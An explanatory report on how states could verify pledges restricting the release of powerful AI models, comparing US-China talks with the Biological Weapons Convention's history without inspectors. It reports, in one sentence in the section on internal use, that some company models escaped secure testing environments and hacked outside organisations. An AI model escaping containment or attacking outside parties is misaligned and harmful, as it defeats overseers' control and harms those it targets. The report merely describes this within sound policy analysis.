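# Verifying international pledges on the capabilities and release of AI models

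## What a release pledge is and what verification means

A release pledge is a state's promise about whether, when or under what conditions others may obtain AI models built by developers under its jurisdiction. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping its promise. In arms control, verification of limits on missiles, warheads and chemical plants is decades old, but it barely exists for AI models. As of early December 2026, no known release pledge allowed one government to check another's compliance.

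Governments might want promises from each other because restraint by a developer in one country achieves little if a developer in another gives away an equivalent model a few months later. This became a practical concern in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the US developer Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software, and strictly limited its release. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot published Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's most advanced offering on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China (2026).

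### Two states and one promise

Suppose two states promise each other to stop their developers from publishing the weights of any model above a stated level of danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can alter the model and run it on their own machines, out of the developer's sight.

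If a company in one of these states finishes a powerful model and has not released it six months later, an observer in the other capital cannot tell from that alone whether the state has kept its pledge. The government may have tested the model, found it above the line and held it back. The company may never have meant to publish it, because it earns more by selling access. Or the company may have secretly given a copy of the weights to a partner abroad. A milder case of this uncertainty arose in the spring of 2026, when the Chinese technology group Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time and some outsiders wondered whether this was a sign of things to come. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* leans towards company strategy as the explanation, because three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, continued to publish their models.

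If the weights appear online, the release is public and the other state can download the model and run its own tests, so the only remaining dispute is whether the model exceeds the danger level. But Transpacifica points out that taking down an open-weight release has no practical effect, because copies stay online. A check after publication can support a complaint and perhaps deter the next breach. To prevent a breach, somebody has to examine the model before its developer releases it, which means asking a state to open up what its companies guard most closely.

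### The vocabulary of checking

Monitoring means collecting observations, such as satellite pictures, test results and download counts. Verification means judging from those observations whether a party has kept a particular promise. For example, measuring how much power a data centre draws is monitoring, while concluding from that figure that the owner has trained a forbidden model would be verification, though power draw alone would be weak evidence. Enforcement is the response to a breach, which can range from a diplomatic protest to sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement. Verification does not force anyone to stop, but the other parties can use it to learn that they have cause to act, ideally while action can still help.

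The ways of getting evidence differ mainly in how much the checked state has to cooperate. *National technical means* require no cooperation. They are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it uses without entering the other state's territory. The phrase goes back to the US-Soviet arms treaties of 1972. A *remote check* is also done from a distance but needs some cooperation, such as access for sending test questions to a model or a signed report from the hardware it runs on. In a *declaration*, a state lists its own relevant sites, stocks or activities, which gives other states specific claims to test. *On-site inspection* puts foreign or international inspectors inside a declared or suspected site. States resist inspection more than any of the other methods, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against germ weapons, has never had inspectors.

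An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that publishing weights does not necessarily give users the training data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model, if at all, only through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another).

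*Internal use* is use inside the developer or a government, without any release. It may be the largest gap in any release pledge, because a government could withhold a dangerous model from the public and give it to its own cyber forces without breaking its pledge. Keeping a model internal also does not make it safe. The Straits Times reported that, by early August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations.

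### Five kinds of pledge

"Controlling release" can mean at least five different promises, each broken in a different way. In the table, "covered model" means a model that meets whatever threshold the parties have agreed on.

| Pledge | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|
| No open release | A developer publishes the weights of a covered model. |
| Testing before release | A developer makes a covered model available without completing the agreed tests, or after the model has failed them. |
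| Advance notice | A covered model reaches outside users before the other state has had the agreed warning. |
| Restricted access | Someone outside the approved group gets to use a covered model or obtains its weights. |
| Limits on building | Anyone trains a model beyond the agreed limit, whether or not they ever release it. |

A pledge to give advance notice is the easiest of these to check. The other state compares the date of the notice with the date of the launch, and the two states can only disagree about what counts as a launch. This pledge is also the weakest, because it lets a state release any model after giving proper notice.

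A testing pledge requires much more trust. The other side must believe that the tests took place, that the testers reported the results honestly, and that the model on sale is the one they tested. Developers alter models all the time, so the model on sale may differ from the tested one.

Users tend to get around promised access restrictions by going through intermediaries. US companies officially bar users in China, yet *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that American models are popular with Chinese researchers, who reach them through overseas proxies with the tacit permission of the Chinese authorities. If companies cannot keep out a group of users despite commercial and legal reasons to do so, a foreign government will find it even harder to verify that they have.

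A limit on building models is the only promise in the table that covers internal use, and the only one not tied to a public event. A state that suspects a breach has no release date or downloadable model to examine, so it must look for evidence in chips, buildings and electricity use.

The pledges can be combined, as in MacCarthy's proposal. He wants a neutral technical body to set standards for three dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control) and authorised auditors to test every model against them before deployment, including open-weight models. For foreign open-weight models, the US would make distributors responsible, such as cloud providers and the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, which could host only models that had passed. This part would not need China's consent, but a developer could still make a model available by putting a single copy on a server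 outside American reach. MacCarthy hopes that China would adopt a similar regime or use the American one, but he would start with only an exchange of information about risks and how to assess them, without expecting agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun at about that modest level. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a dialogue that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents involving national security. The two sides adopted the idea at the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their announcements of 25 and 26 September, which match almost word for word. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in or by November,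 and a bilateral channel for incidents. However, the White House text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". President Trump uses the term for artificial intelligence in general, so it does not refer to more advanced systems or set a threshold.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes no major breakthrough at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups were worthwhile. The two sides made no pledges about releasing models. An incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, and a state can use it faithfully while its developers release whatever models they choose.

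Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they include no means of enforcement or verification and restrain neither country's development of AI. She classes them as confidence-building measures, by which she means voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to turn into a crisis. Reducing that risk is useful, but it is a different task from detecting cheating. Her guide to what such steps might achieve is the set of Cold War measures between the United States and the Soviet Union.

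Nothing in the weeks since she wrote on 6 November has overturned her reading. On 10 November Bessent came closer to the subject of release than any official had in September. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods falls short of a promise to test, but it could be useful groundwork, because two governments that measure danger differently are unlikely to agree on whether a model is too dangerous.

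In the week of the next summit, VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the emergency incident channel was not yet operational. Reuters also reported, citing unnamed people briefed on the preparations, that communication had depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The US had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI always under human control.

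The American side made two further claims the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when anyone would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks at some length, and they include nothing about exchanging testing practices.

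The military understanding deserves some caution because no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The promise also concerns use inside armed forces, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than a release.

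A fourth meeting was still due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reviewed the state of relations on 3 December. The two sides' progress on crisis communications between their militaries gives a fair idea of the pace to expect. They already have working groups and regular meetings in this field, and in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on it. In November they were still finalising the memorandum, and differing views inside the US administration had slowed the work.

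### How each country controls releases at home

Neither government has promised the other anything about release, but both have begun to control it at home. These controls matter for verification because a state can keep a pledge about its companies' models only if it has some control over those companies.

**The United States** has a voluntary review, outlined in an executive order of June 2026, in which companies submit their most advanced models to the government. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the resulting framework covers closed models, which officials review under agreed security terms, and the White House does not plan to publish it. The evidence that open-weight models are exempt comes largely from unnamed sources. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, cited people familiar with a closed-door White House meeting on 4 August who said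 officials had told leading US companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing. Axios separately reported that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The two accounts support each other, but outsiders cannot check the exemption's exact scope because the text is unpublished.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. But the government may have more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. MacCarthy, writing in July, describes a de facto licensing regime in which US authorities use export controls to decide which models go to the public, which go only to approved users and which go to nobody. If he is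 right, Washington already has enough power to carry out a pledge on restricted access, whether or not the review is mandatory.

The companies have also accepted some outside scrutiny under a separate White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and none of the milestones gives foreign governments access to the auditors' findings.

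**China** has sent mixed signals, and the most dramatic report is the least well sourced. On 8 July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Chinese authorities had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The story relied on three unnamed people. Two said the talks had covered both open and closed models, and two said the scope was still under discussion and might include only future models. A week later, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. Nothing since then has fully confirmed this.

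In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi supported open source but also called for security and controllability. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against considering his support for open source without that call. He argues that the Chinese government insists on both development and security, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

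On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of export controls. The proposal is softer than the July report suggested. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft as covering the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, including two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. Its account and Shivam's differ on whether size alone brings a very large model under the rules, or whether the developer must also have trained it on "important data", a legal category of sensitive Chinese information. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but providing access through websites, apps or APIs would not. The controls exclude technology already in the public domain, and exports of open-source AI would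 get streamlined treatment such as automatic licences.

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement took effect at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies before it happens, and must also register transfers already under way. It finds no precedent for such an interim regime in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and argues that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Within a week, on 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

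American officials review closed models that companies volunteer, but not open weights, while the Chinese draft covers the transfer of weights but not online access. To keep a pledge not to publish dangerous weights, the United States would have to create a control that it has just declined to create, and China would have to refuse some of the licences that it now proposes to grant automatically. Declarations could one day draw on China's export registrations and the results of American reviews, but each government designed these records for its own use, and a rival would have to take their contents on trust.

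## What the Biological Weapons Convention shows about a ban without inspectors

Two governments that want a pledge on releasing AI models but cannot agree on inspectors could make the pledge anyway and trust each other to keep it. The Biological Weapons Convention has relied on such trust since it came into force in 1975. It now has 189 member states, but no organisation checks whether they comply. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls it essentially "a gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". Most members seem to have kept their word, but the Soviet Union, one of the founders, secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

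### A ban that depends on purpose

In Article I, each member promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include making medicines and protecting people from disease. The article also forbids weapons and equipment for spreading them in war. It contains no list of banned germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but not to put them in a bomb.

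Because the convention bans work on germs according to its purpose, it also covers germs that nobody could have engineered in 1972. But this makes a breach hard to recognise. Someone who finds a tank of bacteria can't tell whether it is a breach without knowing what the owner wants it for. Even an honest explanation from the owner may not settle the matter. A country that wants to protect its soldiers has good reason to study how an enemy would infect them, and some of that work looks just like preparing an attack.

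A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can raise the matter under Article V, which requires members to consult each other and cooperate to solve any problem that arises. It can also complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI, and all members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But each of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto an investigation, which in practice protects them and their close allies from one. Members have seldom used either article.

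### Why the negotiators left out inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons but allowed countries to own them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons for later. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and still valued them, so a ban on them would raise harder arguments about verification. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until March 1971. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the convention.

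Nobody at the talks had a convincing way to inspect. British officials accepted that an inspector could not reliably tell weapons work from vaccine work, and suggested instead that the UN should investigate reports that biological weapons had been used. The superpowers' drafts left out even these investigations. The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors into the country for most of the Cold War, so it would probably not have signed a treaty that required inspections.

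The United States had little reason to insist on verification. President Nixon had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be good weapons, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A treaty without verification therefore required the United States to give up nothing more, and it believed it could tolerate some cheating. The same reasoning could justify an unverified pledge on AI only for a government that would hold its models back anyway and could tolerate a rival secretly breaking the pledge.

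### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1973 and 1974, after the convention was signed but before it entered into force, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially served civilian medicine and industry. Its scientists secretly turned plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases into weapons, and the Soviet military ran its own laboratories as well. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Throughout this time the Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies.

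The cover worked because much of it was real. Biopreparat made vaccines and other civilian products, and a fermenter looks the same whatever grows in it. Foreigners had no right to visit the sites, and any who did visit would have needed expert knowledge to see through the explanations.

The first strong clue that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention came from an accident in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax. At least 66 of them died. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but could not prove its case, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

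Evidence that could separate the two explanations existed from the start. Bad meat would have infected people through the gut, wherever in the city they had bought it, while a leak would have infected them through the lungs, and only downwind. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was finally able to work in the city, where it interviewed the families of the dead and mapped where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that began at the military laboratory and ran in the direction of the wind on a single day, 2 April. Farm animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had said that the military was to blame.

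People who had worked in the wider programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some of the equipment. In 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end, and Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States and gave a still fuller account. Russia agreed that year to further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never let visitors into its military laboratories.

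The convention had been in force for about fourteen years before a defector revealed the scale of the breach to outsiders. The lack of inspections also harmed the United States, which was keeping its promise. Alibek later wrote that he had always assumed the Americans had a secret programme and changed his mind only after touring their old sites in December 1991. The United States had given up its weapons two decades earlier but had no way to prove it to the people whose behaviour it most wanted to change.

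### Voluntary reports and a study of 21 measures

Members began to worry about the lack of checks well before Pasechnik defected. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, through what are called confidence-building measures, on topics such as their high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Nobody audits the reports, and the Soviet Union took part in the early rounds while Biopreparat was at full strength.

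Participation is still patchy. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites official figures showing that 113 states submitted reports in 2025 and 74 of them kept theirs restricted. The public can therefore read reports from only 39 states, about one member in five. A blank or missing form is weak evidence of anything, because many governments lack the staff to fill it in.

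In 1991 members also asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and listed 21 possible measures. Just over half were measures that could be done from outside a facility, including tracking scientific publications, studying satellite pictures and taking samples nearby. The rest required going inside to interview staff, look at key equipment, audit records or medically examine workers for signs of exposure or vaccination. For each measure the experts asked how well it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect commercial secrets.

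The experts concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention and could increase confidence "to varying degrees" that members were meeting their obligations. They did not claim that any measure, or all of them together, would reliably detect cheating. Governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the report, depending on whether they thought a partial check was better than none.

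### The protocol that Washington rejected

In 1994 the members decided to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty and gave the job to the Ad Hoc Group. In March 1997, more than two years into its work, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) reported that even the possible structure of a legal instrument needed further discussion. By early 2001, after more than twenty sessions, governments still disagreed about how extensive visits should be and about export controls on biological equipment. The chairman proposed a 210-page compromise text to resolve these disputes.

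His draft would have required members to declare their most relevant biological facilities. A new international organisation would have regularly visited declared sites and investigated suspicious sites and events. Inspectors could have compared the declarations with what they found, and the investigations were meant to cover sites that a cheating member had not declared.

In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft protocol and the approach behind it. The American negotiators argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect, because inspectors would spend their time at declared sites while a government with something to hide would work elsewhere or clean up before they arrived. They also argued that visits would expose secrets. A rival could learn a drug company's production methods, or find out from a defence laboratory which diseases American soldiers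 had no protection against. On this view the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry and an extensive defence programme, would carry most of the risk and learn little in return.

Many specialists criticised the decision, including Meselson and the arms control analyst Amy Smithson. They thought it undermined international efforts against the spread of such weapons and was hard to reconcile with the US government's own warnings about germ weapons in Iraq and elsewhere. Supporters of the protocol also replied that it could be worth having even if it didn't catch every cheat. A state that hid a weapons factory would have to lie in its declarations and keep the lie consistent year after year, and a defector or an intelligence service might disprove any of its false statements.

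Iraq provides some evidence for this view. It signed the convention in 1972, then built biological weapons, and ratified the convention only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. UN inspectors, who had far stronger powers than the 2001 draft proposed, noticed that Iraq had imported much more growth medium, the nutrient that bacteria feed on, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, unable to explain the surplus, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. But getting this admission took four years in a defeated country under sanctions, and no great power would accept those conditions.

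The American argument was stronger for small programmes. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that US defence researchers had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, partly to find out whether anyone would notice such purchases. The plant made only harmless bacteria. It showed how easily a state could set up a workshop without declaring it. It also showed why a government might fear inspections, since a foreign inspector who found the plant would have had trouble telling whether it was defence research or a breach of the convention.

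So the two sides were partly talking about different kinds of cheating. A protocol of this sort might well have hindered a program as large as Biopreparat, but it would probably have missed one housed in a few rooms in a desert. The United States treated the risk of missing small programs as decisive. It proposed no other international inspection system to replace the protocol, and the Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, although its mandate has never formally ended.

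### The talks since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when a review conference of the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, said in August 2026 that its main achievement had been "to break a 21-year-old deadlock", according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Compliance and verification is only one of the working group's seven topics, which range from scientific cooperation to finance. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

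Even full success would not bring inspectors soon. In October 2025 the chairman circulated the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which recommends another working group devoted to verification alone. The new group would examine on-site and remote checks, mandatory declarations, rapid investigations of alleged breaches and whether to create a permanent agency. Members could run voluntary trials with industry in the meantime. The draft also states that confidence-building measures, such as the annual reports, can complement verification but should not replace it, a question that had been open since the 1980s.

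Under that draft, the new group would report to the review conference due in 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature. The chairman has since suggested looking for decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once.

The working group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but its December session closed without a final report. When talks resumed in February 2026, the first day brought "few significant advances", according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). In August the American delegation questioned whether verification arrangements could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes days of closed meetings in which a Dutch diplomat looked for wording on what the proposed verification group would be allowed to discuss.

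The facilitator found an acceptable text on the last day by borrowing from Article I of the convention. It allowed the group to discuss prohibited activities, germs and toxins including their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. In the unofficial United Nations transcript, he explains that he tried not to prescribe too much of what experts should discuss, which is probably why the text passed. After more than fifty working days, the delegates had agreed on a list of subjects for a later discussion but had not decided whether there would ever be inspections.

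By the end of the August session, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the report's wording, formally or in informal talks, but agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members adopt the whole report. The remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export restrictions, where some states want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to refuse it. Russia and Iran had also objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. The group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and Bencini warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

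The convention's history suggests that governments would find it hard to add checks to an AI pledge after signing it. Once a treaty without inspectors is in force, a member can block inspections by withholding its consent. A pledge between two countries would be easier to amend than one among 189, but either country could still veto the change. Each would also have lost some bargaining power, because it could no longer refuse to sign until the other accepted inspectors.

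### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States, which had rejected the protocol, would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, welcomed the speech as a sign of political interest from a government that had long resisted such proposals. But he reported that biological weapons experts, even those enthusiastic about AI, did not believe it could close the gap alone. By early December 2025 he had seen no further action from the administration. The daily reports by CBW Events on the August 2026 session described several American objections to the draft text but no American proposal for an AI system.

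An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review describes in detail what such a system might do. Software could translate and compare the annual reports, point out missing entries, and check the reports against public records such as budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. If a laboratory that usually published a great deal suddenly stopped, or a country began buying unusual equipment, the system would flag the change for a human analyst. A government could then ask for an explanation under Article V. The article proposes a one-year voluntary trial using only information from outside the facilities.

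This could make existing information more useful, but it faces the difficulties that defeated earlier schemes. Two thirds of the annual reports are restricted, so a system that relied on public data would reveal most about the most open countries. A state could withhold information or supply false records. Members would also have to agree on who runs the system, and many would hardly trust one built by an American company and controlled by an American agency. Above all, an unusual pattern in purchasing data is a reason to inspect, but the convention gives nobody the right to do so. The article accepts that software cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

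### How AI models compare with germs

AI resembles biology most closely in its dual use. A model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief break in, just as a fermenter can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons programme. Intent is harder to judge with AI. A vaccine laboratory has no need for tonnes of anthrax, so quantity gives an inspector a clue to the owner's intentions. A model offers no comparable clue, because it is the same file whether its owner means to attack or defend. An AI treaty that copied Article I and banned models with hostile purposes would therefore be almost impossible to check. A pledge not to release models above a certain danger level avoids this problem, because releasing one breaches the pledge whatever the developer intended.

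Hidden sites are a smaller worry while a model is being trained. The most advanced models need large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to conceal than a few rooms of laboratory equipment. But Biopreparat hid large factories among ordinary industry, and a data centre that trains a forbidden model can similarly look from the outside like one that runs a shopping site.

Once trained, an AI model is easier to hide than a biological weapons programme. A model with two trillion parameters, the size mentioned in China's draft export rules, fits on a portable drive, since it takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter. A weapons programme can also restart from a small frozen sample, but it must then grow, process and store its product. A copied model can run as soon as somebody has enough chips, and copying leaves no trace on the original.

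Fear of losing commercial secrets will provoke at least as much resistance to inspections as it did in 2001. A visitor to a drug company might learn a valuable process but would still need years and a factory to exploit it, whereas someone who copies the weights of a closed model has the finished product. This objection is much weaker once a developer has published its weights, because testing them reveals nothing the company still wanted to hide. Other states can therefore investigate a breach of the pledge against open release with less risk to the developer's secrets than a breach of any other pledge.

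The treaty's drafters were thinking mainly of government programmes, whereas private developers build nearly all the leading AI models. Article IV does oblige each member to stop banned activities on its territory, but a government can only stop activities it knows about. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The attack failed because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, and the authorities did not understand what had happened until years later. If a private developer published a forbidden AI model, its government could say that it had not known or had not been able to prevent it, and other states would have to decide whether to believe this. The question would be especially awkward for the United States, whose review of advanced models exempts open weights.

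Insiders might talk sooner than they did in the Soviet Union, at least in countries where staff change jobs freely and speak to journalists. But thousands of people kept Biopreparat's secret for some fifteen years, and a government that wanted to use an unreleased model could confine the knowledge to a small team. Even a two-year delay would probably make a revelation too late to matter, because the model would by then be well behind newer ones.

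### A breach that everyone can see

The most important difference is how a breach becomes known. A state that breaks the germ-weapons ban will try to hide it, and the convention provides no means of detecting it. A developer could hardly break a pledge against open release in secret, because publishing a model's weights means making them available to outsiders.

Two states could therefore sensibly accept a pledge of this kind without an inspectorate. A breach would still be discovered too late to undo, but neither state could hide its cheating behind a false front for fourteen years. The certainty of discovery should also deter a government that cares about its reputation or fears retaliation, but it will do less to deter a company that its government cannot control.

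None of this helps with models that are kept out of public view, which are much like a hidden stock of anthrax. Other states may see nothing, or may notice only the effects and argue for years about the cause, as they did over Sverdlovsk. A government that accepted an unverified pledge against building or secretly using such models would be taking the kind of risk the United States took in 1972, and it should ask whether it could withstand the consequences if the pledge were broken.

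### What the norm is worth

The United States lost that bet but suffered little for it. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons against the West, and biological weapons did not spread around the world as many people had feared. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, calls this an underlying success and gives the convention much of the credit. No state today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to use them. The treaty also gave the defectors' stories more weight. It meant that Pasechnik revealed a broken promise as well as an alarming secret, and it put Yeltsin under more pressure to shut the programme down.

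It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Many governments may have stayed away from germ weapons because such weapons are unreliable in battle and dangerous to one's own side, as Washington believed before the treaty existed. Without inspectors, nobody can be sure how well the ban has worked. The belief that few members have cheated rests on the same sort of evidence that failed to reveal Biopreparat until 1989. The one widely known violator was among the most powerful members, and the norm seems to have done most to restrain states that were not strongly tempted.

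A norm against releasing dangerous AI models would start from a weaker position than the norm against biological weapons. Few people in 1972 would have disagreed that using germs as weapons was, in the words of the convention's preamble, "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Publishing a model has no such stigma. Many researchers regard it as a public service, Xi Jinping has praised open source, and companies gain customers and prestige from it. A release pledge would also require governments to hold back products that their own industries are eager to release, whereas most generals in 1972 hardly wanted the weapons their governments gave up.

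## Wording the pledge so that a breach can be recognised

For a breach to be recognisable, the drafters of a pledge have to settle in advance which act breaks it, which models it covers, whose conduct the state answers for, and from what date it applies. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed only that "neither party will allow the release of dangerous AI models." Both could readily sign this because each could interpret it as it liked. A government might argue that selling online access is not a release, or that a model is safe because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. It could also say that it never "allowed" what a private company did. If a powerful model then appeared online, the two governments would argue about what the pledge meant before anyone had examined the model.

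### Which act and which models

Publishing weights is the easiest act to police because it is public. When a developer gives a copy to one foreign customer, or gives a few chosen users API access, most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. A ban on "making a model available" would cover all of these acts, but the parties could prove only some of them. Giving each act its own clause, which states the kind of proof that applies to it, is safer.

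A pledge's exemptions need to be worded as carefully as its ban. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which 35 states voluntarily restrain their exports of missiles and related technology, exempts technology "in the public domain". The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines this as technology that people may pass on without restriction. The exemption makes sense for rocketry textbooks, but in a pledge against open release it would let a developer exempt a model by publishing it, which is the very act the pledge bans. Such a pledge should exempt only models that were already public when it took effect.

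It is also hard to say what counts as one model, because developers constantly retrain and shrink their models and outsiders alter the published ones. Goldsmith points out in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that people can modify open models and pass them on under pseudonyms, often through sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Counting every altered copy as a new breach would put a state in constant violation because of people it could neither name nor stop. But if altered copies never counted, a developer could publish a slightly weakened model and let an anonymous helper restore what was missing.

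A workable rule is for the pledge to specify a small amount of further training and to judge a published model by what it can do after that training. If the model then has a forbidden ability, publishing it was the breach, and later copies do not count as further breaches. If bringing out the ability takes far more training, responsibility passes to whoever retrained the model and to the state where they work.

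### Whose conduct, and from when

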